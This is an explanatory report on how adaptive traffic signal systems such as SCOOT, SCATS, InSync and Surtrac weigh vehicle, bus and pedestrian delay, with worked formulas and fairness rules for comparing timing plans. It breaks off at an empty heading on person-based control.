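# Whose delay counts: what adaptive traffic signals optimise, and what they teach about objectives for AI that runs shared systems

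## How traffic signals share out waiting time

Traffic signals let some streams of vehicles and people through a junction while holding the rest, so giving one group more green time makes others wait longer. Adaptive signal control is software that continuously adjusts signal timings in response to measured traffic. Cities have used it for about half a century, mostly to keep vehicles moving, and engineers have usually judged it by vehicle delay. They have often accounted for pedestrians, bus passengers and cyclists only roughly, or not at all.

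### The parts of a signal plan

A traffic signal runs in cycles, each a full rotation through all its greens. The cycle's length sets how often each user gets a turn. A phase is the part of the cycle in which a given set of movements has green, such as traffic along the main road or traffic from the side street. Each phase's share of the cycle is its split. A main road with a 55% split in a 100-second cycle gets 55 seconds, a few of which go to the yellow light and a short red while the junction clears.

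The offset between neighbouring signals is the time from the start of green at one to the start of green at the next. If two signals stand 300 metres apart and traffic moves at 40 km/h, an offset of 27 seconds lets a group of cars reach the second light as it turns green. Engineers call this a green wave. The signals normally need to share a cycle length, because otherwise the offset would change with every cycle. Someone walking the same 300 metres at 5 km/h takes 216 seconds and may arrive at any point in the cycle. An article in The Conversation lists this among the reasons pedestrians wait longer than drivers.

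Pedestrians have their own intervals inside a phase. They may start to cross during the Walk interval, and the flashing "don't walk" that follows gives people already in the road time to finish. The first edition of the US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives 7 seconds as the usual minimum Walk, 4 seconds where few people cross, and 10 to 15 in busy places such as city centres. The time to finish is the crossing distance divided by a walking speed, so an 80-foot road takes 23 seconds at 3.5 feet per second. With a 7-second Walk, the two intervals last 30 seconds in total, but people may start to cross only in the first 7. Anyone who arrives in the eighth second generally waits for the next cycle, even if the cars alongside have a green light for another half a minute.

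### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

The simplest signals follow a fixed plan. An engineer works out the cycle, splits and offsets in advance, and the signal repeats them whatever the traffic. Most cities keep several plans for different hours. Toronto's system can hold 256 plans but generally runs five, for the morning peak, afternoon peak, midday, night and weekend. Fixed plans are predictable and need no sensors, but they cannot respond when traffic differs from what the engineer expected.

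Vehicle-actuated control adds detectors. A vehicle that arrives at a red light places a "call" for its phase. The phase runs for at least a minimum green, and each further vehicle extends it by a few seconds. It ends when the gap between vehicles exceeds a set value or the green reaches its maximum. The controller can skip a phase that nobody has called, and can likewise skip a Walk signal if nobody has pressed the button. Engineers can prevent skipped Walks by switching on pedestrian recall, which shows Walk in every cycle without a button press.

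Adaptive control goes further and recalculates the plan itself. The two best-known systems are SCOOT (Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique), from Britain, and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), from Australia. *sumoITScontrol* (2026), a collection of controllers for traffic simulations, includes a simplified version of both that first adjusts the cycle length for a whole group of junctions, then the splits at each junction, then the offsets between them. The main input is the degree of saturation, which measures a lane's traffic relative to what it could carry in the cycle. In this version, the common cycle length depends on the highest degree of saturation in the group, so a pedestrian at a quiet junction may wait longer because of a queue several streets away.

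The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025) reports a 2023 survey in which only 36% of state highway districts and 21% of local agencies with signals used adaptive control. Most of those using it applied it at fewer than a quarter of their junctions.

### How demand reaches the controller

All of this depends on what the sensors detect. The most common sensors are video cameras and inductive loops, which are wires set into cuts in the road surface. Vinayak Dixit, a transport engineer at the University of New South Wales, told Duong in *Pedestrians should get the green light on traffic signal prioritisation* that loops respond to anything metallic. A controller can use a series of loop readings to count passing vehicles and detect when the queue has gone, but not to distinguish a full bus from an empty one.

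Pedestrians usually have a push button. Pressing it places a call, just as a car on a loop does, but further presses add no information, and anyone who doesn't press goes undetected. *Provision for all* (Jackman and Hutt, 2011), a paper on SCOOT in London, describes estimating pedestrian demand from the time between the end of one pedestrian green and the next first press. If the button is regularly pressed soon after the green ends, many people are probably crossing. Jackman and Hutt made clear that this gives an average level over a longer period, not a count for any one cycle.

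Faults also affect drivers and pedestrians differently. According to the FHWA manual, a broken vehicle detector normally places a continuous call, so its phase runs to the maximum green every cycle and drivers on that approach get more time than they need. If a pedestrian button stops registering presses, the people waiting beside it may get no Walk signal.

Some traffic signal systems have begun to count pedestrians directly. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* describes thermal cameras near the ferry wharf at Manly, in Sydney, that feed live crowd numbers to SCATS. TRL Software's *Split Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique* lists a function in version 7 of SCOOT that adjusts the length of the pedestrian green to suit the number of people. Both need equipment that an ordinary push-button crossing lacks.

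### Why long cycles carry more vehicles

Every change of phase wastes some time. Drivers take a moment to start, and the junction has to clear before the next stream can enter. This lost time is roughly the same in each cycle however long the cycle is, so a longer cycle wastes a smaller share of the hour. If C is the cycle length, L the lost time per cycle and s the rate at which a queue flows on green, the capacity of the busiest lanes taken together is

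capacity = s × (C − L) / C

Suppose a junction loses 12 seconds per cycle. A 60-second cycle then leaves 48 seconds, or 80%, for moving traffic, and a 120-second cycle leaves 108 seconds, or 90%. With a flow of 1,900 vehicles per hour of green, a standard American value, the longer cycle raises capacity from 1,520 to 1,710 vehicles an hour per lane. An engineer with a long queue and no room to widen the road therefore has a reason to lengthen the cycle.

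The actual gain may be smaller than the formula predicts, because s does not always stay constant through a long green. In *Revisiting the Cycle Length—Lost Time Question With Critical Lane Analysis*, Day, Sturdevant and colleagues (2012) tested six cycle lengths from 80 to 135 seconds over ten weeks at a congested junction in Indianapolis, keeping each phase's percentage of the cycle the same. With the junction's 20 seconds of lost time per cycle, the formula predicts that flow will rise from about 1,420 vehicles an hour per lane at 80 seconds to 1,620 at 135 seconds. The measured averages stayed between 1,341 and 1,435. The highest was at 100 seconds, and the average at 135 seconds was slightly lower than at 80.

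FHWA's *Signal Timing Under Saturated Conditions* offers a likely reason. It timed 1,800 gaps between vehicles leaving a very long queue in Virginia. In the right-hand lane, the gaps grew once the queue had shortened enough for turning cars to move into their own lane, leaving empty space behind them. The gaps in the other two lanes did not change significantly. How much a long green loses therefore depends on the layout of the approach, and each of these studies covers a single junction. They give good reason to doubt that going from 100 seconds to 135 helps much, but they do not overturn the case for avoiding very short cycles at a busy junction.

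### Why long cycles hurt people on foot

A pedestrian's wait follows from similar arithmetic. Let g be the length of the Walk interval. Someone who arrives at a random moment misses the Walk with probability (C − g) / C. A person who misses it waits somewhere between nothing and C − g seconds, and so (C − g) / 2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the formula in the National Academies' *Guide to Pedestrian Analysis* (2022):

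mean wait = (C − g)² / 2C

With a 10-second Walk signal, pedestrians wait an average of about 45 seconds in a 110-second cycle and 36 seconds in a 90-second one. Comparing the two formulas shows how uneven the effects of a longer cycle are.

| Cycle (seconds) | Share usable by traffic, with 12 seconds lost | Mean wait on foot, with a 10-second Walk | Longest wait on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 21 seconds | 50 seconds |
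| 90 | 87% | 36 seconds | 80 seconds |
| 110 | 89% | 45 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 120 | 90% | 50 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 180 | 93% | 80 seconds | 170 seconds |

Doubling the cycle from 60 to 120 seconds raises capacity by an eighth and multiplies pedestrians' mean wait by 2.4. Extending it to 180 seconds adds very little capacity and another 30 seconds to that wait. When traffic is light, long cycles also delay drivers, who wait through longer reds. The interests of pedestrians and drivers conflict most near capacity, where a shorter cycle may leave part of the vehicle queue behind.

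The formula holds for people who arrive at random, cross in one stage and get a Walk in every cycle. The wait can be longer where the Walk appears only after a button press. If the controller cannot start the Walk late, a lone pedestrian who arrives just after it was due to begin must wait for the next cycle. Lone pedestrians then wait half the cycle on average, or 55 seconds instead of 45 when C is 110. Two-stage crossings need a different calculation because people reach the middle of the road in groups and at predictable times.

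Pedestrians' waiting time also depends on the length of the Walk signal. Extending it from 10 to 30 seconds in a 110-second cycle reduces their mean wait to 29 seconds, a bigger reduction than shortening the cycle to 90 seconds achieves. This adds little delay for drivers where the parallel traffic has a long green anyway. It is harder to do where pedestrians cross a main road, because they walk during the side street's short green.

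The National Association of City Transportation Officials, a group of North American city agencies, recommends cycles of 60 to 90 seconds in urban areas. Its *Signal Cycle Lengths* compares a 120-second cycle, which gives the main road 96 seconds and the side street 24, with a 60-second cycle, which gives them 36 and 24. The side street's green is the same length in both but comes twice as often in the shorter cycle, so the main road's share of the time falls from 80% to 60%. But a wide road may take 30 seconds or more to cross, and if the cycle is too short to allow that, people end up stranded on the median.

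### Objectives, limits and weights

Choosing the best cycle requires a decision about what to count, which these formulas don't include. Engineers can build that decision into a system in different ways.

An objective is the quantity that a system is built to minimise or maximise, such as total delay. A limit is a bound that the system may not cross, even when doing so would improve the objective. One limit is the maximum green, which caps how long other movements must wait, however many cars keep arriving. Another is the maximum cycle length. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often* reports that the authorities in Sydney lowered theirs from 110 to 90 seconds in the city centre in January 2018. A weight is the number by which the software multiplies one group's delay before adding up all the delays.

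A timing change might save 40 drivers 5 seconds each and make 6 pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer each. The drivers would save 200 seconds in total and the pedestrians would lose 120. If the signal minimises total weighted delay and everyone has a weight of 1, it makes the change. If pedestrian waiting has a weight of 2, the pedestrians' loss counts as 240 seconds and the signal doesn't make the change. If pedestrian waiting has a weight of zero, the signal makes the change however many pedestrians it delays.

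Adaptive signals can protect pedestrians by giving weight to the number waiting or by limiting how long a crossing stays unavailable. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) covers controllers that, at each step, give green to the movements with the greatest imbalance between the queue before the junction and the queue beyond it. One design adds waiting pedestrians to that calculation, so a larger crowd gets higher priority, though a large enough queue of cars can still outweigh it. Another tracks how long each crossing has been unavailable and serves it once that time passes a threshold. This helps a person alone at night as much as anyone else, whereas the first design does little for them. In simulations, shorter thresholds cut pedestrian delay substantially but let fewer vehicles through and increased vehicle delay.

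The unit of delay matters as much as the weight. Vehicle delay is extra travel time summed over vehicles, so a full bus counts the same as a car with one occupant. Person delay is extra travel time summed over people, however they travel. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) measures both. It divides total vehicle delay by the number of vehicles. To calculate person delay, it counts everyone held up in each second of the test, whether on foot or in a vehicle, and divides the sum of those counts by the number of travellers.

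If a bus with 40 people aboard waits 30 seconds, ten cars with one person each wait 10 seconds, and ten pedestrians wait 45 seconds, the average delay is about 12 seconds per vehicle and about 29 seconds per person. The per-vehicle average leaves out pedestrians, so it would stay the same if their wait doubled.

Kittelson (2022), an engineering consultancy, wrote that American signal timing has traditionally minimised vehicle delay and that the usual software does not calculate delay to pedestrians or cyclists. The software can then report an average vehicle delay of 20 seconds at a junction where pedestrians wait 80. According to guidance Kittelson cites, pedestrians are very likely to cross against the signal when their average wait exceeds 60 seconds. FHWA's *Capacity Analysis of Pedestrian and Bicycle Facilities* passed on a 1998 recommendation that the Highway Capacity Manual, the standard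 American reference, make pedestrian delay a primary measure.

### An early case of allocation by software

A city's signal system is an early example of software that allocates a shared resource at scale. Two conflicting streams of traffic cannot use a junction at once, so the software uses sensor readings to divide the time between them, thousands of times a day, without anyone approving each decision. The people who wait cannot switch to another provider and seldom know the settings. In 1963 Toronto began operating what the City of Toronto describes as the first full-scale computer system for controlling traffic signals, with 1,000 vehicle detectors and, initially, 500 signals. Among on-line control systems of the time, only North America's air defence network was larger. SCATS, begun in 1975, has now reached more than 65,000 intersections in 218 cities and 33 countries, according to Transport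 for NSW's *Who We Are*. SCOOT manages traffic in more than 350 towns and cities, according to its supplier, TRL Software. ITS International's *TRL makes SCOOT software openly available* (2018) put the number of junctions under SCOOT in London alone at about 3,600. SCOOT's newest version adds AI forecasts of traffic up to 30 minutes ahead, as Norman reported in *TRL unveils world's first AI-powered urban traffic control system* (September 2025).

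## What the systems' own documents say they optimise

The founding papers, manuals and official guidance for SCOOT, SCATS and two newer American systems, InSync and Surtrac, set out their control rules. All four systems deal mainly with vehicles, but they differ in whether they add up delays, even out the load between approaches or guarantee a green wave. They account for pedestrians mostly through limits on the timings or functions that developers added later.

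### SCOOT

Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, now TRL, began work on SCOOT in 1973. The founding report, *SCOOT* by Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), describes vehicle detectors placed as far upstream of each signal as possible, ideally just past the previous junction. From their readings the computer builds a profile of how traffic flow varies over a cycle. It adds the usual driving time to the stop line, compares the arrivals with the red and green times, and so estimates each queue. The sum of the average queues is the performance index (PI), which an engineer can extend with two further terms. In symbols,

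PI = Σ (Qᵢ + a × Sᵢ + b × Kᵢ)

Here Qᵢ is the average queue at stop line i, Sᵢ is the number of vehicle stops there, and Kᵢ is the share of the cycle in which a standing queue covers the upstream detector. The engineer chooses the weights a and b, which can be zero. Minimising queues amounts to minimising vehicle delay, because an average queue of ten vehicles over an hour means ten vehicle-hours of waiting. The weight on stops helps save fuel, and the weight on congestion helps keep queues from blocking the upstream junction. None of the three terms includes people waiting at the kerb.

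SCOOT uses the index directly in only one of its three main adjustments. Once per cycle at each junction, the offset optimiser compares the present offset with offsets a few seconds earlier and later, and picks the one with the lowest index on the adjoining streets. The split optimiser runs a few seconds before each change of phase and makes the change early, late or on time, whichever gives the lowest degree of saturation on the fullest approach. The cycle optimiser acts at most once every two and a half minutes, and lengthens or shortens the cycle to hold the busiest junction in an area at about 90% saturation.

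Some later summaries, including the UK government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), describe all three optimisers as working on the performance index. According to the more exact 1981 report, the cycle length follows mainly from a saturation target. This matters for pedestrians because the cycle length largely determines their wait, and SCOOT sets it without calculating their delay.

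Each adjustment is small. The 1999 leaflet gives steps of 1 to 4 seconds for splits, 4 for offsets and 4, 8 or 16 for the cycle. Engineers set the minimum and maximum cycle lengths, which in 1981 were typically 30 or 40 seconds and 90 to 120 seconds. The minimum has to leave pedestrians time to cross. Pedestrians can also benefit when a lightly loaded crossing runs at half the area's cycle length, an option Hunt and colleagues thought particularly valuable for pedestrian crossings. Thirty years later, Jackman and Hutt, both of TRL, wrote that SCOOT's core software still "does not consider pedestrians in its optimisation". It ran the pedestrian phase at whatever point in the cycle delayed vehicles least.

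### SCATS

SCATS has no performance index. A survey of adaptive systems from National Academies Press classes it as rule-based, with no traffic model: simple rules turn what the stop-line loops have just measured into new timings. The central measure is degree of saturation. In an appendix to the National Academies Press survey that collects vendors' own descriptions, SCATS's entry defines this as the ratio of effectively used green time to available green time. A South African signals manual from SARTSMA explains how the system estimates used green, which gives

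DS = n × h / g

where n is the number of vehicles crossing the detector, h is the average time between vehicles in a moving queue, and g is the length of the green. If 12 vehicles cross during a 30-second green and h is 1.9 seconds, they have used 22.8 seconds and the degree of saturation is 76%.

SCATS adjusts the splits slightly in each cycle to keep this figure equal on competing approaches. AITPM's *Traffic Signal Management needs understanding and skills* also describes this rule. SCATS changes the cycle length, by up to 21 seconds at a time, to hold the fullest lane at a target that is typically 90%. Operators can set the minimum and maximum cycle lengths anywhere from 20 to 240 seconds. Offsets favour the streets with the heaviest traffic. Between these central decisions, the controller at the junction can still behave like an ordinary vehicle-actuated one.

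In its guidance, FHWA describes degree of saturation as a surrogate that some tools use for stops and delay. Equal saturation can still leave drivers with unequal delays, because it divides green time in proportion to vehicle numbers. Suppose 28 vehicles arrive each cycle in the main road's busiest lane and 7 in the side street's, and the two roads share 80 seconds of green. Equal saturation gives the main road 64 seconds and the side street 16. Both are then at 83% saturation, but drivers on the side street face a much longer red.

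Someone crossing an 80-foot main road during the side street's green needs about 30 seconds, including the Walk interval, so if that person presses the button, the side street has to stay green that long. The main road's green then drops to 50 seconds and its saturation rises to 106%, so the cycle starts to lengthen. If nobody presses the button, the side street keeps its 16 seconds of green and no Walk appears. Showing Walk only on request can therefore save a lot of green time for vehicles at such a junction, which gives engineers a practical reason to choose it.

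### InSync and Surtrac

InSync, made by Rhythm Engineering in Kansas, uses cameras to estimate the queue in each lane every second. It has no fixed cycle. According to the vendor's description in the National Academies Press appendix, the operator names the main road and the software guarantees it green waves, which the company calls time tunnels. One junction sets the time of the next tunnel, and its neighbours add or subtract the driving time to reach them. If tunnels start 90 seconds apart and last 10 seconds, 80 seconds remain for everything else. For the time between tunnels, InSync calculates the queues' total waiting time under each permitted order of phases and chooses the order with the lowest total.

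In this calculation, InSync treats a pedestrian's call as a requirement that the phase last long enough to walk across. The total it minimises covers queues detected by its vehicle cameras, so the pedestrian's waiting does not count. When the requirements cannot all fit, the software relaxes them in a fixed order. It first moves some left-turning queues into the phase for through traffic, then cuts the time for the queues that have waited least, and finally considers only the tunnels. Read literally, that last step also sets aside a waiting pedestrian's call. The guarantee for the main road is a constraint, so no amount of waiting elsewhere can outweigh it.

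Surtrac, developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, minimises total vehicle delay outright. As Smith, Barlow and colleagues explain in *SURTRAC* (2013), a computer at each junction groups approaching vehicles into clusters and treats each cluster as a job for a machine that can do only one job at a time. In simplified form, it looks for the order of jobs that minimises

D = Σ nⱼ × dⱼ

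where nⱼ is the number of vehicles in cluster j and dⱼ is the delay to each of them. It repeats the search as often as once a second. In the first trial it looked 120 seconds ahead, and each junction sent its expected departures to its neighbours. The ordinary signal controller continued to enforce minimum and maximum greens, although Surtrac extended the maximums.

Suppose eight cars on one street and three vehicles on another reach a junction together, each vehicle takes 2 seconds to pass, and changing phase takes 5 seconds. If the eight go first, the three wait 21 seconds each, or 63 in total. If the three go first, the eight wait 11 seconds each, or 88 in total. The eight therefore go first. But if one of the three is a bus carrying 40 people and every other vehicle carries one, counting people would reverse the decision, because letting the eight go first causes 882 person-seconds of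 delay and letting the three go first causes 88.

Surtrac's developers later changed their wording. *Optimizing for Everyone using Cooperative Adaptive Control* (2019), by Barlow and Kennett, describes a schedule that minimises the delay of "travellers". Barlow works for the company that sells Surtrac. But a few lines later the paper still defines a job as a vehicle count with an arrival and a departure time, and the best schedule as the one with the least delay for all vehicles. The system includes pedestrians and cyclists "as detection allows", and often only push buttons are available. In Quincy, Massachusetts, cameras count the people waiting to cross, and the calculation uses that number directly.

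### Six places where a value choice can sit

Whose delay counts can depend on the choice of sensors, unit of delay, weights, limits, defaults, or method of combining delays.

Signal software can weigh only what its sensors measure or what someone has estimated for it. SCOOT's loops record a mixture of traffic flow and time spent over the loop, and an average vehicle registers about 17 units. A long or slow vehicle may therefore count for more than a small one, however many people are inside. A city that knows how many people its buses usually carry could still weight each detected bus by that number, even if it cannot count the passengers on a particular one.

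Weights can favour a street, a type of vehicle or an outcome such as fewer stops. The 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet mentions SCOOT weightings for streets with many buses, and Jackman and Hutt describe bus priority levels from 0 to 6, which can depend on how late a bus is. In most of the systems in the National Academies Press survey, the local controller often handles bus priority, outside the main optimisation. UTOPIA, an Italian system from the 1980s, is an exception because the objective function it minimises includes the travel time of public transport vehicles alongside that of other traffic, although its vendor lists no term for pedestrians.

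Limits can protect any group, including drivers. SCOOT does not extend a green for a bus if this would push the junction's saturation above a set level, so bus priority works best where there is spare capacity. Jackman and Hutt also recommended protecting pedestrians by not letting bus priority skip a pedestrian phase, except possibly where that phase appears more than once per cycle.

How a system combines delays determines whether many small gains can outweigh one long wait. They can in Surtrac, because it adds delays up. SCOOT's split rule is based on the fullest approach, and SCATS equalises saturation, but neither rule includes the longest time any person has waited. At most Surtrac junctions, at least one pedestrian phase runs by default, so some pedestrians get a Walk signal without pressing a button.

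| Place | SCOOT | SCATS | InSync | Surtrac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Upstream vehicle loops; push buttons; crowd sensors at some crossings | Stop-line loops; push buttons; thermal cameras at Manly | Cameras aimed at vehicles; pedestrian calls | Vehicle detectors in each lane; often only buttons for pedestrians |
| Unit | Vehicles, measured by flow and time over the loop | Green time used by vehicles | Queued vehicles | Vehicles, plus pedestrians where cameras count them |
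| Weights | Stops, congestion, chosen streets, bus priority level | Offsets favour the busiest streets | Operator chooses the main road | Equal for each vehicle; optional priority for buses and pedestrians |
| Limits | Minimum greens; shortest and longest cycle | Minimum greens; cycle bounds between 20 and 240 seconds | Minimum and maximum greens; guaranteed green waves | Minimum and maximum greens; optional maximum wait on foot |
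| Combining delays | Fullest approach sets splits; total queue sets offsets; busiest junction sets cycle | Equal saturation sets splits; fullest lane sets cycle | Lowest total queue waiting, after the green waves | Lowest total delay |
| Defaults | Pedestrian phase at a fixed point in the cycle | Phases without a call can be skipped | Pedestrian calls wait for a time the software selects | Some pedestrian phases on recall at most junctions |

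### Adding pedestrians to SCOOT

SCOOT's developers added active bus priority in 1996. Pedestrian priority came later, and at first only at crossings away from junctions. The UK government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *Integration of Pedestrian Traffic Signal Control within SCOOT-UTC Systems* (2009) explains how it worked. The central computer normally allows the pedestrian phase only during a window of 1 or 2 seconds at a fixed point in the cycle. Pedestrian priority opened that window earlier and kept it open until the usual point.

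Suppose the cycle lasts 80 seconds and the usual window comes at second 60. If the window now opens at second 45, someone who pressed at second 20 crosses 15 seconds sooner, and someone who presses at second 50 gets the signal straight away. If the crossing is so busy that somebody is always waiting when the window opens, the pedestrian phase starts at second 45 in every cycle. The phases are still 80 seconds apart, so pedestrians gain nothing, while drivers stop at a worse moment for traffic. The software therefore monitors recent cycles and reduces the priority as demand becomes more frequent.

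Priority was highest when traffic was light and pedestrians had waited a long time. Waiting times fell by nearly 20% at the test sites, but the leaflet said the benefits were limited when traffic was heavy. It recommended first running these crossings at half the area's cycle length. To minimise pedestrian delay, an authority could disconnect a crossing from SCOOT and let it respond to gaps in traffic, but this would delay vehicles more at busy times.

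The 2009 Traffic Advisory Leaflet stated that there was "no facility at present" for pedestrian priority at junctions. The same software update improved how SCOOT handled crossings with sensors that detect when people have finished crossing. This could reduce vehicle delay by around 10% at junctions where the pedestrian phase ran in every cycle, but it brought pedestrians no direct benefit.

The next major version, in 2010, let operators lengthen the green man, the British Walk signal, at junctions. Jackman and Hutt describe up to four priority levels, each of which adds a chosen number of seconds and raises the saturation that SCOOT will accept. Operators have to accept the higher saturation for the extra crossing time to help. If vehicles share 60 seconds of green at 90% saturation, giving 4 of those seconds to pedestrians raises saturation to 96%. With the target still at 90%, SCOOT would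 lengthen the cycle, and people would wait longer for the next green man.

When this version set the level automatically, its only input was the timing of button presses. TRL's *Pedestrian SCOOT System* (2014) describes a further change, requested by Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. Sensors now measured the crowd, and SCOOT set the length of each green man accordingly. Previously, SCOOT had adjusted the green man over five-minute intervals, usually using a timetable that classed demand as low, medium or high. The first trials took place outside Balham and Tooting Bec underground stations.

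Measuring pedestrian demand can lengthen the green man, which helps crowds get across, but it can also shorten it. TRL lists a shorter minimum green man and less vehicle delay among the benefits. The headline results are a 12.5% reduction in delay and 4.6% fewer vehicle stops. Jackman and Hutt had reported the same results three years earlier for junctions newly under SCOOT, before the Balham and Tooting trials began, so the figures are not evidence of what the pedestrian sensors achieved.

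### London's newer control software

TfL has since commissioned a replacement for SCOOT. A 2018 notice on the UK government's Contracts Finder describes a contract for a "Real Time Optimiser" with an initial ten-year term ending in March 2028. TfL receives a share of any revenue from selling the system elsewhere, so it has a commercial interest in the product as well as a public one.

The optimising software is FUSION, which Siemens Mobility developed with TfL and support from the University of Southampton. The launch announcement from ERTICO, a European transport technology partnership, contrasts FUSION with SCOOT, which minimises vehicle delay and stops. FUSION uses data from buses and connected vehicles, and its stated aim is to optimise junctions and crossings for the needs of all road users. Intertraffic's *Next gen adaptive traffic management*, an article featuring FUSION's product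 lead, says SCOOT was built around the car and does not distinguish well between different types of traveller. This is a competitor's view, but it is consistent with what SCOOT's own developers wrote.

Yunex Traffic (2024), the former Siemens traffic business, announced in June 2024 that its new control system was running all of London's 5,500 signal sites. TfL operates the signals through this platform. Its presence at every site does not mean that FUSION sets the timings at all of them, or that they all have sensors to count pedestrians. As of 2026, London has replaced the old platform and has an optimiser with a broader stated aim. Applying that aim still requires numbers, such as how much extra waiting by drivers is acceptable to save one pedestrian a minute.

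Tees Valley Combined Authority's *New technology to slash delays and boost bus reliability* (2025) announced that FUSION was operating at 40% of eligible sites in its part of north-east England, and that average daily delays at a busy junction in Stockton had fallen by almost a third. This early figure does not separate pedestrians from drivers, so we cannot tell from it whether the new software divides waiting time between them differently.

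### What operators can set, and what sensors rule out

Suppliers can reasonably answer that the software is neutral and the operator sets the policy. SCOOT operators can change the maximum cycle time, the saturation target, the weights and the pedestrian priority levels. SCATS operators set their own cycle limits. InSync lets operators choose a different main road at different times of day. Surtrac can guarantee pedestrians a maximum wait or give a bus more priority when it is full or late. The 2009 Traffic Advisory Leaflet calls the maximum cycle time in SCOOT "a local policy matter".

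A lower maximum cycle and pedestrian recall both help people on foot without any new sensors. A city with ordinary loops and buttons could therefore run a cycle shorter than 120 seconds if it accepted longer queues.

Sensors do rule out finer choices. Suppose an operator wants to weight pedestrian delay by the number of people waiting, but the system receives only a button press and treats it as one person. No single weight can correct for the missing count, because a weight of 30 would be right for a crowd of 30 but would overvalue a lone pedestrian thirtyfold. As of 2011, SCOOT's cyclist-specific functions worked mainly where cyclists had their own lanes.

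Developers also decide which settings operators can use to set policy. In 2009 a council that wanted to put pedestrians first at a SCOOT junction could shorten the cycle but not raise their priority within the optimisation. A function that allowed this arrived a year later, but it was optional, and Jackman and Hutt reported that it had seen only limited use in London. Many operators may leave the defaults in place.

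Documents cannot show which settings are in force on a given street. SCATS can be set to a maximum cycle of 90 seconds or 240, and at a junction running at its maximum, pedestrians wait about three times as long on average with the 240-second setting. The system may also not be adapting at all. Hunt and colleagues list six levels of optimisation for a SCOOT junction, the lowest of which leaves it on a fixed plan, and a SCATS junction usually reverts to a timetable if it loses contact with the central computer. To know what applies at a particular crossing, someone has to obtain its stored settings or record what the signals do.

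## Theory: how the way delays are added up decides who waits

Even with a perfect count of everyone at a junction, a signal system needs a rule for comparing one group's delay with another's. Several rules are in use, and they can rank the same two timing plans in opposite orders.

Suppose a junction serves 1,200 cars an hour, carrying 1.2 people each on average, and 300 pedestrians. Under Plan A, people in cars wait an average of 20 seconds and pedestrians wait 50. Under Plan B, people in cars wait 26 seconds and pedestrians 30. Switching from A to B makes the 1,440 people in cars wait 6 seconds longer on average and the 300 pedestrians 20 seconds less.

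### Sums, caps and the worst-off

Let n be the number of vehicles in a group, p the number of people, d the group's mean delay and w its weight. The three rules that add delays up are

total vehicle delay = Σ nᵢ × dᵢ (vehicles only)

total person delay = Σ pᵢ × dᵢ

weighted person delay = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × dᵢ

Plan A has less total vehicle delay than Plan B, at 24,000 vehicle-seconds per hour against 31,200. It also has less total person delay, but by a much smaller margin, at 43,800 person-seconds per hour against 46,440. Compared with A, B adds 8,640 person-seconds of delay for people in cars and saves pedestrians 6,000. The plans therefore tie when a second of pedestrian waiting counts as much as 8,640 / 6,000 = 1.44 seconds of delay in a car, and B is better above this break-even weight. Controller records from Sydney allow the same calculation for real crossings.

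A cap instead requires dᵢ ≤ D for every group, whatever the totals. A cap of 40 seconds on any group's mean wait rules out Plan A and leaves Plan B. A 40-second cap on each individual's wait instead would rule out both plans, because with a 10-second Walk in every cycle, mean waits of 50 and 30 seconds correspond to longest waits of 110 and about 69 seconds.

Max-min fairness makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Here it minimises the largest dᵢ, which is 50 under A and 30 under B, so it also selects B. If two plans tie on the worst-off group, the rule compares the next worst-off. It ignores the size of everyone else's losses. A plan in which everybody waited 29 seconds would rank above B, although it would add 4,320 seconds of delay for people in cars to save pedestrians 300.

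*FairSCOSCA* (2026), a simulation study of signals on main roads, matches such measures to schools of ethics. It pairs total delay with utilitarianism, average delay with the economist John Harsanyi, and maximum delay with John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. With a fixed number of travellers, the average and the total always rank plans the same way. The fourth measure is the Gini index, which is zero when everyone waits equally long. At the invented junction it falls from 0.17 under A to 0.02 under B. But it would fall to zero if people in cars also waited 50 seconds, which would help nobody. The study compares vehicles from main roads with vehicles from side roads, so a plan could score well on all four measures and still leave pedestrians waiting a long time.

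### One formula from efficiency to max-min

Alpha-fairness joins these rules into a family with a single setting, α, for how strongly to favour people who have less. It works with benefits, which people want more of, so the planner must first convert delays. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, do this for a call centre by taking a fixed value for the service and subtracting the cost of the wait. At a junction, the benefit in seconds could be u = v − d, where v is the value of getting across. The planner then picks the plan with the highest

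W = Σ uⱼ^(1−α) / (1−α), or Σ log uⱼ when α = 1

added up over every person j. When α is 0, W is the plain sum of benefits, which ranks plans exactly as total person delay does. When α is 1, equal percentage changes in benefit count equally, a rule known as proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the choice approaches max-min.

Suppose v is 100 seconds and everyone waits their group's mean. People in cars then have a benefit of 80 under A and 74 under B, and pedestrians have 50 and 70. At α = 2, maximising W means minimising the sum of 1/u, which is

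Plan A: 1,440/80 + 300/50 = 24.0

Plan B: 1,440/74 + 300/70 = 23.7

Plan B is therefore slightly better. At α = 1 Plan A is better, and Plan B overtakes it at about α = 1.4. If v is 200 seconds, Plan B overtakes it between α = 3 and α = 4, because a 50-second wait takes away a smaller share of the benefit. Knowing a city's α is therefore not enough to tell which plan it would run.

### Adding ten buses

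Now suppose ten buses an hour, each carrying 40 people, use the side street, and their mean delay falls from 50 seconds under A to 30 under B. The buses are less than 1% of the vehicles but carry nearly a fifth of the people.

| Measure | A, no buses | B, no buses | A, with buses | B, with buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total vehicle delay (vehicle-seconds per hour) | **24,000** | 31,200 | **24,500** | 31,500 |
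| Total person delay (person-seconds per hour) | **43,800** | 46,440 | 63,800 | **58,440** |
| Person delay with pedestrians weighted 2 | 58,800 | **55,440** | 78,800 | **67,440** |
| Longest mean wait of any group (seconds) | 50 | **30** | 50 | **30** |

The better plan on each measure is in bold. The buses reverse the result for person delay but barely change vehicle delay. An average of 14 people on each bus would be enough to reverse the person-delay result, so the buses need not be full. The break-even weight on pedestrian waiting falls from 1.44 to about 0.11, because the time bus passengers save already offsets most of the time people in cars lose. Pedestrians at this junction wait less mainly because they happen to cross at the same time as the buses.

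### Person-based signal control

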